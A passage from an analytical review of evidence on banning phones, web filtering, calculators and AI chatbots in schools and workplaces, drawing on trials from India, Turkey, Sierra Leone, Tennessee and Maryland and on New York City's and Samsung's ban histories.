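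Some of these results no longer look contradictory once we consider how much each ban reduced phone use. In Chile, the restrictions reduced phone use in class only modestly, so there was little reason to expect better scores. The Chilean result is evidence about weak bans. Schools can't use it to predict the effect of locked pouches, or use the strong English result to predict the effect of a ban announced only by a poster.

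Other screens may also explain some of the disagreement. Swedish schools took up computers early, and the Swedish researchers suspected that pupils already relied on laptops in lessons, so a phone ban removed only one distraction among several. FutureEd also mentions a case study in which Swedish pupils mostly used their phones between tasks, not during teaching. Most of the English bans date from before laptops were common on pupils' desks, when a pupil without a phone had fewer other distractions.

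The largest effect comes from Spain. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that phone bans there improved science results on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, by the equivalent of nearly a year of learning. That is at least 15 times the one to two weeks in the Harvard study. The Spanish researchers compared two regions that had banned phones with the rest of the country, so their estimate would include the effect of anything else that changed in those two regions. A phone ban alone is unlikely to have produced a gain that large.

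The studies also disagree about who benefits. Weaker pupils gained most in England, girls in Norway and boys in Florida. If these were all real effects of phones, each place would need its own explanation. A simpler explanation is that researchers who divide pupils into many groups will usually find, by chance, one that gained more than the rest. Burland and colleagues had far more students than anyone else and found no significant difference by starting score or type of school.

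The only randomized trial took place in India. Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen ran it for a semester at 10 colleges and universities and published it in *Science* in October 2026. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they randomly assigned whole cohorts of students either to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture or to carry on as usual. Grades rose by 0.07 standard deviations in the phone-free group. Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive field experiment suggests classroom phone bans modestly improve college grades* that the gains were concentrated among weaker students and those in their first year.

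This is roughly seven times the Harvard effect, possibly because of the setting. FutureEd points out that these lecture halls had few laptops or tablets, so a box for phones may have removed every screen in the room. College students also have more control over their attention than a closely supervised 12-year-old. But observers who made spot checks in India thought students without phones looked more distracted, possibly because they missed checking them, according to the abstract of an earlier version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). The students themselves didn't report being more distracted. The abstract also reports no significant change in students' well-being or overall digital use.

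Critics said the trial's small effect was overstated. The psychologist Ferguson (2026), in *Yet Another Study Finds No Reliable Effect of Banning Cellphones*, noted that the effect of 0.07 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.021) despite a sample of some 16,000 students. He thinks effects this small are often noise, and contrasts 0.07 with a popular benchmark of 0.4 for successful school policies. Downes (2026), in *Phones impede learning*, passed on another education writer's complaint that *Science* should be embarrassed to call 0.07 a "sizable signal".

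The benchmark is unreasonable, because large school trials rarely reach even 0.2. The objection about significance is also weaker than it looks, because students in the same cohort share lecturers and exams. That means 16,000 students in a limited number of cohorts provide much less information than 16,000 assigned individually, so we would expect a small, real effect to produce a modest p-value. Random assignment also avoids a problem in every other study here, which is that schools with bans differ from schools without them. The result could still be due to chance, since a difference this large would turn up in about 1 trial in 50 if the boxes did nothing. The trial is the best evidence that removing phones can improve learning, but it studied adults in lecture halls with no other screens, and few American classrooms are like that.

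A ban may not be the best rule even where it beats doing nothing. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) describes research that found the best results when teachers allowed phones and told students exactly how to use them for the lesson. The argument for teaching AI instead of banning it is similar. This approach depends on teachers having a use for phones that helps with the lesson and on students sticking to it, which is easier to arrange for one study than for every classroom in a district.

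### Web filters

If students move from phones to school laptops, schools can restrict what they do there too, because the schools own the laptops. American schools already run the necessary software. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet access to block obscene images, images of child sexual abuse, and images that are harmful to minors. The act doesn't require anyone to block games, YouTube or chatbots. Districts that block them are using a filter they had to buy anyway, as Los Angeles now does with AI.

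Filters let through some sites they should block and block others that students need, a mistake librarians call overblocking. A filter usually sorts websites into categories, and a school that blocks a category loses everything the supplier has put there, rightly or wrongly. In 2012 a federal judge ordered the Camdenton school district in Missouri to stop using a filter that blocked websites supportive of gay students while allowing sites that condemned homosexuality. The supplier had filed the supportive sites under "sexuality" and the condemning ones under "religion". Two years later the American Library Association complained that schools were blocking far more than the law required, and that students without internet access at home suffered most.

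In the break-even formula, overblocking is an unintended loss of *b*. A filter category called "AI tools" could easily cause the same problem by including a translation program or a site that reads text aloud. That would harm the English learners and disabled students whom New York's exceptions are supposed to protect.

The best evidence that blocking distractions helps learning comes from Portugal. In *Broadband in School* (2014), Rodrigo Belo, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang studied schools there between 2005 and 2009, when the government was connecting them to fast internet. Schools that used the connection more did worse on the national ninth-grade exams. To check that weak schools weren't simply using the internet more, the researchers used each school's distance from the provider's equipment, which affected the quality of its connection but should not otherwise have affected exam results.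 They estimated that broadband, at the average level of use, had lowered grades by 0.78 standard deviations. Pupils did relatively better at schools that blocked sites such as YouTube.

An effect of 0.78 SD is much larger than any in the phone studies, probably in part because it was measured in schools' average grades. These vary much less than individual pupils' grades, so the same change in marks counts as more SDs. The YouTube result is less secure than the broadband result because schools chose whether to block the site, and a principal who blocks it may also be stricter about homework and attendance. Still, it suggests that the pouch studies miss distraction on schools' own computers. In Portugal the distraction was on those computers, and grades seem to have fallen less at the schools that blocked it.

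Filters look weaker when the aim is to protect teenagers from what they might see. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute used surveys of more than 18,000 young people in Europe to estimate that 17 to 77 households would have to install a filter to keep one teenager from coming across sexual material. These filters were in homes rather than in schools, and parents may have installed them in response to something that had already happened, which would make filters look less useful than they are. But the finding fits with what happens to phone use after school, since a teenager who can't see something on one device can see it on another, or on a friend's.

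The two results on filters are consistent because the filters had different purposes. A school that wants pupils to do their exercises needs to block YouTube only during the lesson. A parent who wants a child never to see pornography has to block it everywhere, and one gap is enough to defeat the filter. An AI filter in a school has some of both purposes. It can stop a pupil from asking a chatbot for the answer during a lesson, which may be most of what matters for a pupil who is learning to read, but it does very little to stop pupils from using a chatbot for essays they write at home.

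Prinstein and Evans want districts to restrict phones and also block social media, games and general-purpose AI on school networks and devices. Otherwise, they argue, a phone rule leaves the same material available through "a second channel". A district that took this advice could test the filter's effect by locking up phones in every school at once and extending the filter to a randomly chosen half of the schools first. If scores rose only in that half, students in the other schools had been shifting their attention from phones to laptops.

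## Whether keeping a tool away protects skill: calculators and AI tutors

Unlike phones and video sites, which distract pupils from their work, calculators and chatbots do the work for them. Schools that keep calculators or chatbots away from pupils usually want to protect a skill, expecting that children who do long division by hand or write their own paragraphs will get better at those tasks. Researchers tested that expectation for calculators over several decades and are now testing it for AI.

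School rules on calculators were less uniform than critics of AI bans often suggest, and some are still in force. These critics often say that schools banned calculators, saw their mistake and gave in.

### The rules on calculators

A basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974, and very few classrooms had one, according to Ellington's *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000). Two years later the cheapest cost $8. *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (Everill, 2025) describes teachers who knew that students were probably using calculators for homework whatever the school said. In 1976 an administrator in the Princeton school district saw a danger in "the school not dealing with the question because the kid has them anyway". A rule against calculators in homework was a soft ban, and it had the same weakness as a rule against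 ChatGPT now, because students could use the tool at home anyway.

The US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged calculators in class as early as 1974, but most teachers kept them out. Ellington cites a 1982 report that fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let students use them in math lessons, although by then almost every home had one.

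The best-known protest came in 1986, when John Saxon, a textbook author and former Air Force officer, led a picket of teachers outside the council's annual meeting in Washington. They objected to calculators in the early grades, before children had learned arithmetic by hand, in effect asking for an age limit. The council's 1989 standards instead called for every student to have a calculator available at all times, from kindergarten on.

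Countryman and Wilson (1991), in *Living in a Mathematical World*, explained why they had stopped barring calculators from some classes and parts of some tests at a Philadelphia school. By then some students had calculators on their wristwatches, and Countryman and Wilson thought students ought to be using them. They wanted college entrance exams to require calculators, because an optional calculator favors students who can afford a good one. The SAT, the main American entrance exam, began to allow calculators in 1994 but didn't require them. From 2016 it had one math section with calculators and one without, until the digital version of 2024 allowed them throughout.

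By 1978 most examination boards in England allowed calculators in at least some papers for 16-year-olds, according to Foxman and Duffin's *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*. Teachers often took an exam ban to mean that pupils couldn't use calculators at any time during the course, according to a 1982 government report quoted in Chartered College's *The calculator in maths curriculum*. In 2014 England removed calculators from the national tests that pupils take at the end of primary school, at 10 or 11, but exams at 16 still allowed them in at least half of the assessment.

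Exams that allow calculators also limit which models students can use. The TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator that Texas Instruments introduced in 2004, has hardly changed since. Everill points out that it remains common in American classrooms partly because it does so little. Students can't use it to reach the internet or a chatbot, so examiners accept it.

Comparing countries doesn't show which calculator policy was best. In international tests in 1991, Switzerland and Korea did well and kept calculators out of class until late in secondary school, while England and the United States had liberal policies and low scores in number. But France and the Soviet Union scored well without bans, and England's number scores were already low in 1981, before its schools generally had calculators. Foxman and Duffin also cite surveys in which English primary teachers were reluctant to use calculators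 that the policy allowed, so a country's policy was a poor guide to what its pupils did.

### What the calculator studies found

Comparisons between classes are more useful. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in a meta-analysis. Most compared pupils who used calculators in math lessons with pupils who didn't. Because the studies in a meta-analysis often use different tests, researchers convert each result into standard deviations (SDs) and then average them, usually giving more weight to larger studies, where chance matters less.

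A single average of the calculator studies isn't meaningful, because they measured two different things. Some let pupils use calculators in the final test, which shows what they can do with the tool, while others took the calculators away, which shows what they have learned. The second result is the relevant one for protecting arithmetic, since a pupil who has forgotten how to multiply can still score well with a calculator.

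Hembree and Dessart found that calculators, added to ordinary teaching, generally improved the paper-and-pencil skills of average pupils. The exception was Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, where average pupils who used calculators for a sustained period did worse at basic skills by hand.

Ellington, whose dissertation Dessart supervised, repeated the analysis with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. Pupils of every grade and ability did better when they had calculators in the test. Weaker pupils in all grades and average high school students also improved at paper-and-pencil work when they were tested without calculators. Calculators neither helped nor hindered the basic skills of strong pupils, or of average pupils up to grade 8. Her 2003 article, which covered 54 studies, reported mixed results but no harm in tests without calculators.

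Her summary doesn't settle what happens in grade 4, because its result for average pupils combines kindergarten through grade 8, which could hide a loss in one grade. Lott (2002), then president of the NCTM, acknowledged that fourth graders who often used calculators had lower scores in the 2000 national tests. In grades 8 and 12, frequent users had higher scores. These results fit Hembree and Dessart's exception but don't confirm it, because teachers may give calculators to nine-year-olds who are already struggling, and many of the 17-year-olds who use them every day are taking advanced math.

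Ellington also found too little evidence to say whether skills lasted after the lessons ended or carried over to other work. Her main results came from classes that taught math in the traditional way and added calculators. They suggest that calculators do little harm to children who are still being taught to add, but they can't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching addition.

From 1986, some primary schools in an English project gave children calculators at six and didn't teach them the standard written methods. According to Foxman and Duffin, the children's mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use, and an Australian project that had comparison classes got very similar results. Duffin had evaluated the English project herself, and its schools had agreed to take part and received a lot of support. She and Foxman concluded that children could become fluent by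 learning mental arithmetic before they got calculators or by learning both together. Both approaches involve teaching a lot of mental arithmetic, which probably matters more than when children get calculators.

Bans on calculators in lessons seem to have protected very little skill, except perhaps around grade 4. But many places kept exams without calculators throughout this period. This may partly explain why calculators in lessons did so little harm, because pupils who expected to do sums unaided in exams still had to learn how.

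### Chatbots and unaided exams

Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran the equivalent test on a chatbot with high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with unrestricted access to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that these students solved more practice problems than others but did worse on later exams taken without GPT-4. Another group used a version that gave guidance as a tutor would, and they avoided this harm.

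Most pupils who practiced with calculators did no worse by hand, but students who practiced with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot did worse without it. One likely reason is that a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do, while GPT-4 could set up the problem and solve it.

The same thing seems to happen when students use chatbots without being assigned to. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describe a study of an American math practice platform where students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems with graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in effort or teaching should have affected both kinds of problem, so the difference suggests that chatbots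 were the cause.

In other experiments, students learned more with a chatbot than without one. Contractor and Reyes of Middlebury College found that college students with access to AI scored 0.25 SD higher on a test of what they had learned, and the gain persisted a week later. They also found that students who asked AI to explain ideas had larger delayed gains than those who had it generate text. Those who generated text wrote better essays while they had AI, but lost the advantage when they had to write without it. However, the students chose how to use AI, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

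Many teachers would let students use AI only after they had tried the work themselves. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, the economists Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested a version of that rule on 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read on their own before they could use an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor throughout. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. Even a brief ban on access seems to have lowered these students' scores. But they were adults working for a reward, and a 12-year-old with homework due has more reason to ask for the answer and stop there.

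### AI tutors in ordinary classes

The most impressive classroom result comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 48 math classes in grades 7 and 8, with 1,763 students, either to use the Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Students with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the range of plausible values was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it published its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and run the tests.

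The chatbot was in a mode meant to guide students instead of answering for them. Teachers set the goals of each lesson, had students work in pairs on one device, and led a discussion afterwards. Students mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations with it. Qualified teachers are scarce in these classrooms, so the same lessons might add less where the ordinary teaching is better.

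Stronger students benefited most. The researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Supervised AI can therefore widen the gap between strong and weak students in the same classroom, even when every pair has a device. Brizard, who worries that a ban would leave poorer children behind, assumes that they would benefit from AI at school as much as other children do.

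In a two-year study of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole grades to practice on Khan Academy, a learning website, during daily remedial math sessions. The site came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asked questions and gave hints but withheld answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which included math software without a chatbot. Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, and by about 0.14 SD for a student who took part for the whole second year. The program cost about $15 per student per year, less than a phone pouch, and the gain was several times larger than in the more favorable pouch study.

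The AI probably contributed little to these gains, which were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo would predict. Students also rarely used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in just 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

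If the Tennessee result holds elsewhere, New York's students will lose almost nothing where the city only switches off a product's AI tutor, but they may lose useful practice where it removes the whole product.

Younger pupils used AI tutors even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials that gave elementary students time in the school day for an AI reading program. Nearly half of those working alone never used it, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. Having an adult sit with students raised use by a few minutes at most. New York's high school pilots expect 15 minutes a week on the writing program Quill, and students may well fall short of that too.

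### When an AI tutor lowered grades

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of an AI tutor built into courses at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. When sections of the same course were compared, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29 SD, though this result is less certain. Students with the tutor also participated less on the course website, by 0.90 SD, and the estimated grade losses were larger for first-generation college students.

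The researchers suggest that the tutor drew students away from the course's existing learning activities. A final grade can include marks for homework and participation, so part of the loss may reflect missed tasks rather than weaker knowledge. But students seem unlikely to learn more by doing less of the course. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares this trial with another by one of the same researchers, in which a little AI practice in math seemed to help struggling middle schoolers.

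A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result for college students. Instructors in 55 classes designed their own AI tools, such as tutors, exam practice and simulated business meetings, with technical help from the research team. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to use the tools at once and others to wait at least a term, then used difference-in-differences to compare exam scores with those from earlier terms of the same classes. On exams that students took without AI, scores rose by 0.32 SD for individual students and 0.26 SD for whole classes.

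The class figure is probably the better one because it includes everyone. Students in classes with AI could keep their individual scores out of the study, and about a fifth did, so the first figure may leave out some weaker students. But even the class averages may be biased, because the instructors who designed the tools also set the exams. They chose their measures before they knew which group they were in and kept them consistent from term to term. Even so, an instructor who has spent a summer building an exam coach may unintentionally write an exam that suits it.

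Li and colleagues write that their result contradicts earlier negative studies, including Bastani's. It conflicts less with Bastani's than they suggest, because the tutor version in Turkey had already avoided the harm, and Bastani and Sungu are part of the 19-university team. It does conflict with the Maryland result, which Li and colleagues attribute to instructors designing tools for their own classes. They may be right, but their trial was too small to show which designs worked.

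None of the trials in ordinary courses tested a ban. Students in the comparison groups could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. The trials measured what an official AI tool added to whatever students were already doing. A rule that stopped private use might have a different effect from withholding the official tool.

### Whether use matters more than presence

Researchers who try to reconcile these results usually conclude that how students use AI matters more than whether they have it. Walker and colleagues cautiously agreed in November 2026, having judged that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their database on AI in education could show cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, although neither use consistently improved learning. Schwartz (2026), who covered the review for Education Week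 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noted that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

The Harvard economist David Deming is more optimistic. He read 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which would inflate the share of positive results. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), Deming answers that 9 of the 14 studies he could confirm as pre-registered were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. This is only partly reassuring, because 14 is a small number and both counts would miss any registered trial whose results were never released.

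Pooled results deserve even more suspicion, because researchers now combine studies of different chatbots, tasks and tests, while Hembree and Dessart could average studies of a device that barely changed. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, described an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reported benefits. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 Stanford review of 20 studies, found that current tools often improve students' work while they have access, but that the gains can weaken or disappear in tests without AI. A meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds of test would overstate the benefit and hide the loss that supporters of bans are worried about.

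The best evidence that how students use AI matters is the Turkish trial, because the researchers randomly assigned students to an unrestricted chatbot or one that coached them, and only the unrestricted chatbot did harm. Most of the other evidence is weaker, since students in those studies chose how to use AI. Some of it points the other way. Students with unrestricted access did better in the experiment with 334 university students, and students with a tutor built for the course did worse in Maryland. The claim could also become impossible to disprove, because anyone can describe a failed trial afterwards as a case of bad use.

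A well-designed tutor doesn't guarantee good use either. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, so AI's ability to explain is probably no longer the main obstacle. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology could already be a good tutor for a motivated student, but that most students didn't use it that way. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), he and other colleagues tried structuring the practice more tightly for more than 6,000 middle schoolers in the same county. Students with AI attempted fewer questions, and any gain on a test a week later was marginal.

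Teachers' use of AI also affects pupils. New York City lets teachers plan lessons with AI but not grade with it, and the evidence so far doesn't favor planning over grading as clearly as that rule does. Walker and colleagues found that teachers with AI-drafted feedback gave students more and better feedback in the same time. In another study, an AI support tool for teachers reduced their students' motivation and confidence. Feedback isn't the same as a grade, though, and the second result comes from a single study.

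If use is what matters, Illingworth's objection that a school ban takes away only supervised AI carries more weight. An exam taken without AI can also affect what students do at home, because it gives those who have copied all term a reason to stop. Deming describes a course at Brown University that banned AI but set its midterm as a take-home exam. The average score was 96%. The professor then announced a supervised final, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%. The final may have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much students had cheated, but the ban without supervision hadn't prevented cheating on the midterm.

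There is much less evidence on either side for young children. Only five of the 42 studies of student tools in the Stanford review were done in American K-12 schools, and the review found no evidence on whether gains last. The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials began at grade 6 and grade 7. Below that age, the trials of the reading program mainly show that children left alone with an AI tutor hardly use it, so schools that remove one may lose little. Nobody has yet followed children who learned to read or add with a chatbot long enough to find out whether they have an equivalent of the grade 4 problem.

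## Why bans are lifted and sometimes return

Officials lift bans for at least four reasons. People may be ignoring the ban. It may be unfair because it burdens some people much more than others. A safer substitute may have arrived. Or opinion about the technology may have changed, among the public or among the people in charge. So the end of a ban doesn't by itself show that the ban failed, although critics of AI bans often cite the end of earlier ones, on calculators or on ChatGPT in New York City's schools, as proof of failure.

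Of the reasons for lifting a ban, only widespread disobedience shows that the ban didn't work. A ban lifted because it was unfair may need a better design, and one lifted because a safer substitute arrived may have done its job. A change of opinion is almost no evidence of how well a ban worked.

### New York's phone ban, 2006 to 2015

New York City once banned students from bringing phones onto school property, so they had to leave them at home or store them elsewhere. The ban had lasted more than ten years when the city lifted it, according to WNYC's *De Blasio Lifts Cell Phone Ban; Lets Schools Set New Tech Policies* (2015). One of the toughest periods of enforcement began in 2006, when officials used mobile scanners to find and confiscate more than 3,000 phones. Education Week (2014) reported that the executive board of the teachers' union responded by voting unanimously to oppose the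 ban.

Strict enforcement later shrank to the 88 buildings with metal detectors, most of them in poorer neighborhoods. Newsday reported in 2012 that people widely ignored the rule elsewhere. The regulation was therefore an access ban in the 88 buildings and close to a soft ban everywhere else. In *Mayor de Blasio and Chancellor Fariña to Lift School Cell Phone Ban* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2015), Mayor Bill de Blasio compared the ban to "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the US military's former policy on gay service members. His son took a phone to school, according to Education Week.

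Where schools did enforce the rule, students paid to store their phones. Education Week (2012) described thousands of teenagers leaving them in trucks parked near their schools for a dollar a day, or up to $180 a year. The Nation's *Storing Students’ Banned Cell Phones is Big Business in New York* reported that one 18-year-old in the Bronx had spent $500, nearly three school years of storage at a dollar a day. The education department opposed storage inside schools because of the liability. At least one school, Maxwell Career and Technical Education High School in Brooklyn, eventually set up a system for checking phones in and out, and de Blasio said that it worked.

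These payments are the closest thing to a measurement of the ban. They show that thousands of students complied at the door. They also set a minimum for *b*, the benefit of the technology, because families were willing to pay a dollar a day for a child to have a phone on the way to and from school. That benefit had nothing to do with lessons, and the city could have preserved it by collecting phones at the entrance.

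De Blasio, who had promised as a candidate to end the ban, announced the change on January 7, 2015, and it took effect on March 2. The New York City Mayor's Office gave as its main reasons that parents needed to be able to reach their children and that the city was enforcing the rule mostly in low-income communities. The office did not argue that the ban had failed to keep phones out of class.

Disobedience probably helped the ban survive. Where principals didn't enforce it, families had little reason to campaign against it. The schools that did enforce it had the fees and lines at storage trucks, and the confrontations with school police that Donna Lieberman of the New York Civil Liberties Union said too often ended in a suspension, a ticket or an arrest. On the day the new policy began, WNYC's *Life After the Ban* (2015) predicted little change at most high schools and a period of adjustment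 in about 80 buildings with metal detectors.

This ban therefore ended more because it was unfair than because people disobeyed it, though it was unfair only because most schools didn't enforce it. Enforcing it everywhere would have been fairer, but would have left many more parents unable to reach their children.

The city's announcement contained no figures on phone use, test scores or discipline, so it can neither confirm nor refute the "positive results" that former mayor Michael Bloomberg remembers. In March 2015, students in buildings with metal detectors gained the right to bring phones inside, while little changed at most other schools. Researchers could still look for those results by using difference-in-differences to compare changes in scores and suspensions between the two groups. The schools with detectors were poorer and may already have been following a different trend, but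 the city has years of earlier records that researchers could use to check.

### What came back in 2025

The policy that replaced the ban in 2015 still let schools restrict phones tightly. Principals could allow phones at lunch or for lessons, or require students to store them all day. If a school didn't promptly write its own policy, a default rule let students bring phones but required them to keep the phones out of sight until the end of the day. On paper, many schools may have gone from banning phones to banning their use.

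New York State passed a law in May 2025 requiring phone-free school days, and the city's version began that September. Mayor Eric Adams said that too much phone use harmed children's concentration and mental health, according to CBS News' *NYC Public Schools announce cellphone ban for upcoming school year*. Officials had hardly mentioned concentration or mental health in 2015, when they talked mostly about calls and texts between parents and children, and to some extent about cheating and cyberbullying.

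The new rule also restores the ban on phone use without the old storage fees or the ban on carrying a phone to school. Under New York City Public Schools' *Cell Phone and Electronic Device Policy*, students may bring phones but must store them from the first bell to the last, and a backpack alone doesn't count as storage. Schools must provide free storage and give parents a way to reach a child in an emergency. They can't suspend a student just for using a phone, though a student who repeatedly refuses to hand one over may face suspension. These changes are what one would expect if unfairness was the main problem in 2015.

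The evidence on the first year is thin. Governor Kathy Hochul's office surveyed nearly 600 educators across the state, according to Orleans Hub's *Governor says cell phone ban at schools has been a success* (2026). The newspaper group CNHI reported that 80% of the teachers and principals thought the ban had helped students connect with each other, and 60% had seen less bullying. Close to half of the respondents worked in New York City. But the governor's office was asking staff about her own policy, and it had no comparison group or measure of phone use. In the national study of locked pouches, students reported no improvement in online bullying.

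Opinion has clearly moved toward phone bans, even among teenagers. *Are Teens Starting to Accept Cellphone Bans?* (Prothero, 2026) described surveys that found growing acceptance of them. Some people who seem to have switched sides may not have. Leonie Haimson, who now wants a two-year moratorium on AI, said during Bloomberg's phone ban that he seemed "totally scornful of the concerns of parents". Her complaint was about how his rule affected families, and someone can hold that view and still want phones out of class.

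The return of a ban doesn't prove that the first one worked, and supporters who treat it as proof would make the opposite mistake from the critics. England's decision to take calculators out of its primary school tests didn't prove that calculators had harmed anyone. New York had no better measurements of its old phone ban in 2025 than in 2015.

### The block on ChatGPT

New York's first ban on a chatbot was much weaker than its phone ban. In January 2023 the education department restricted ChatGPT on school networks and devices. A spokesperson told Fox News that the department was worried about learning, safety and accuracy, and that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". The schools chancellor, Banks, said in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city had put the site on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school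 could ask for access. Students could still use ChatGPT at home, or at school on a phone with its own data connection if the school let them use one.

Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported on May 18 that the city had lifted the block. Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students, who would need to understand it in their working lives. He had talked to technology companies and to teachers who were already using AI. Students at one Queens middle school were asking ChatGPT questions and checking whether its answers were accurate.

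Banks's account fits a change of opinion. He still thought the initial caution was justified, and he did not argue that students were getting round the block, although they easily could have. His account doesn't support the claim that the city tried to keep students off ChatGPT and failed, because the block didn't cover homes or phones and so the city never really tried. He also did not say how many schools had asked for access, or how often students had tried to open the site on the city's network, which would at least have shown how much demand the block was holding back.

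In October 2023 New York City announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its schools (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). In March 2026 New York City Public Schools (2026) published "traffic light" guidance, which recommended AI to staff for brainstorming and first drafts and prohibited it for grading and counseling. The moratorium on student use followed in September. Education Week linked that reversal to a nationwide backlash against technology in schools and noted that the city had a new mayor and chancellor.

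A change of leadership can't fully explain these reversals, though. Banks was chancellor both when the city imposed the 2023 block and when it lifted the block. Kamar Samuels was chancellor for both the March 2026 guidance and the September ban. Each reversal came less than six months after the policy it replaced, too soon for a school system to learn much about that policy's effects.

The new moratorium may work better during school hours than the 2023 block did, partly because the phone rule now requires students to put away their own phones, tablets and laptops for the whole day. Switching off AI on the school's devices therefore leaves them fewer ways to use it.

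### Employers and approved tools

Employers that banned chatbots in 2023 mostly feared leaks of confidential data. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple had restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, that Amazon had warned its staff not to upload confidential information, and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT. In South Korea, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the steelmaker POSCO also had bans, according to Kim (2023), *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*.

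Samsung presented its ban as temporary from the start. On April 28, 2023, it told the division that makes its phones and appliances to stop using chatbots on any device at work, and not to enter company information into them elsewhere. The memo said this would last until the company had prepared security measures, which made the ban close to a moratorium, but with no set end date. The chip division cut back its use of chatbots but did not ban them completely.

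The restriction lasted just over three years, during which Samsung encouraged staff to use its in-house AI, Gauss. On June 12, 2026, the phone and appliance division gave its employees access to ChatGPT, Claude and the business version of Google's Gemini. The company wanted staff to be able to choose the best tool for their work, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). A deal with OpenAI later that month covered all of Samsung's employees in Korea and the division's staff worldwide. They will use ChatGPT Enterprise, which includes data protection and access controls, according to *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* (Lee, 2026).

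So Samsung ended its ban more or less as the memo had promised. But it can't have been waiting only for a secure tool, because JPMorgan had such a tool two years earlier. Nam also reports that Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had recently called for wider use of outside AI services, so the leadership's views probably mattered too.

JPMorgan replaced its restriction sooner, releasing its own assistant, LLM Suite, about 18 months after limiting ChatGPT. The assistant is built on OpenAI's technology, according to NBC San Diego's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*. Walmart and the technology services firm Ensono also went from restricting chatbots to supplying their own. JPMorgan gave employees access in stages, reaching about 50,000 of 240,000 by July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of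 the Year” by American Banker* (2025), the total reached 200,000 within eight months of the launch, partly because of demand from employees.

An employer can be right to lift a ban that is working. Suppose that 60 workers use a public chatbot, each doing 1 unit of harm, and that a ban cuts total harm to 40 by leaving 20 hidden users who do 2 units each. If the employer then supplies a tool with a tenth of the original risk and all 60 workers use it, harm falls to 6 and they regain the benefits of AI. If 10 of them secretly stay with the public chatbot, at 2 units each, the total is 25, which is still less than under the ban.

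In Denmark, bans had become rare by late 2024, but the data don't show why. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 38% of firms there had their own chatbot by then, usually a customized version of ChatGPT. Approved tools can't explain all of the shift, however, because the 2026 revision of their paper found that about four in ten of the firms that encouraged chatbots had no such tool. Some of those firms may never have had a ban, and others may have decided that the risk was smaller than they had feared.

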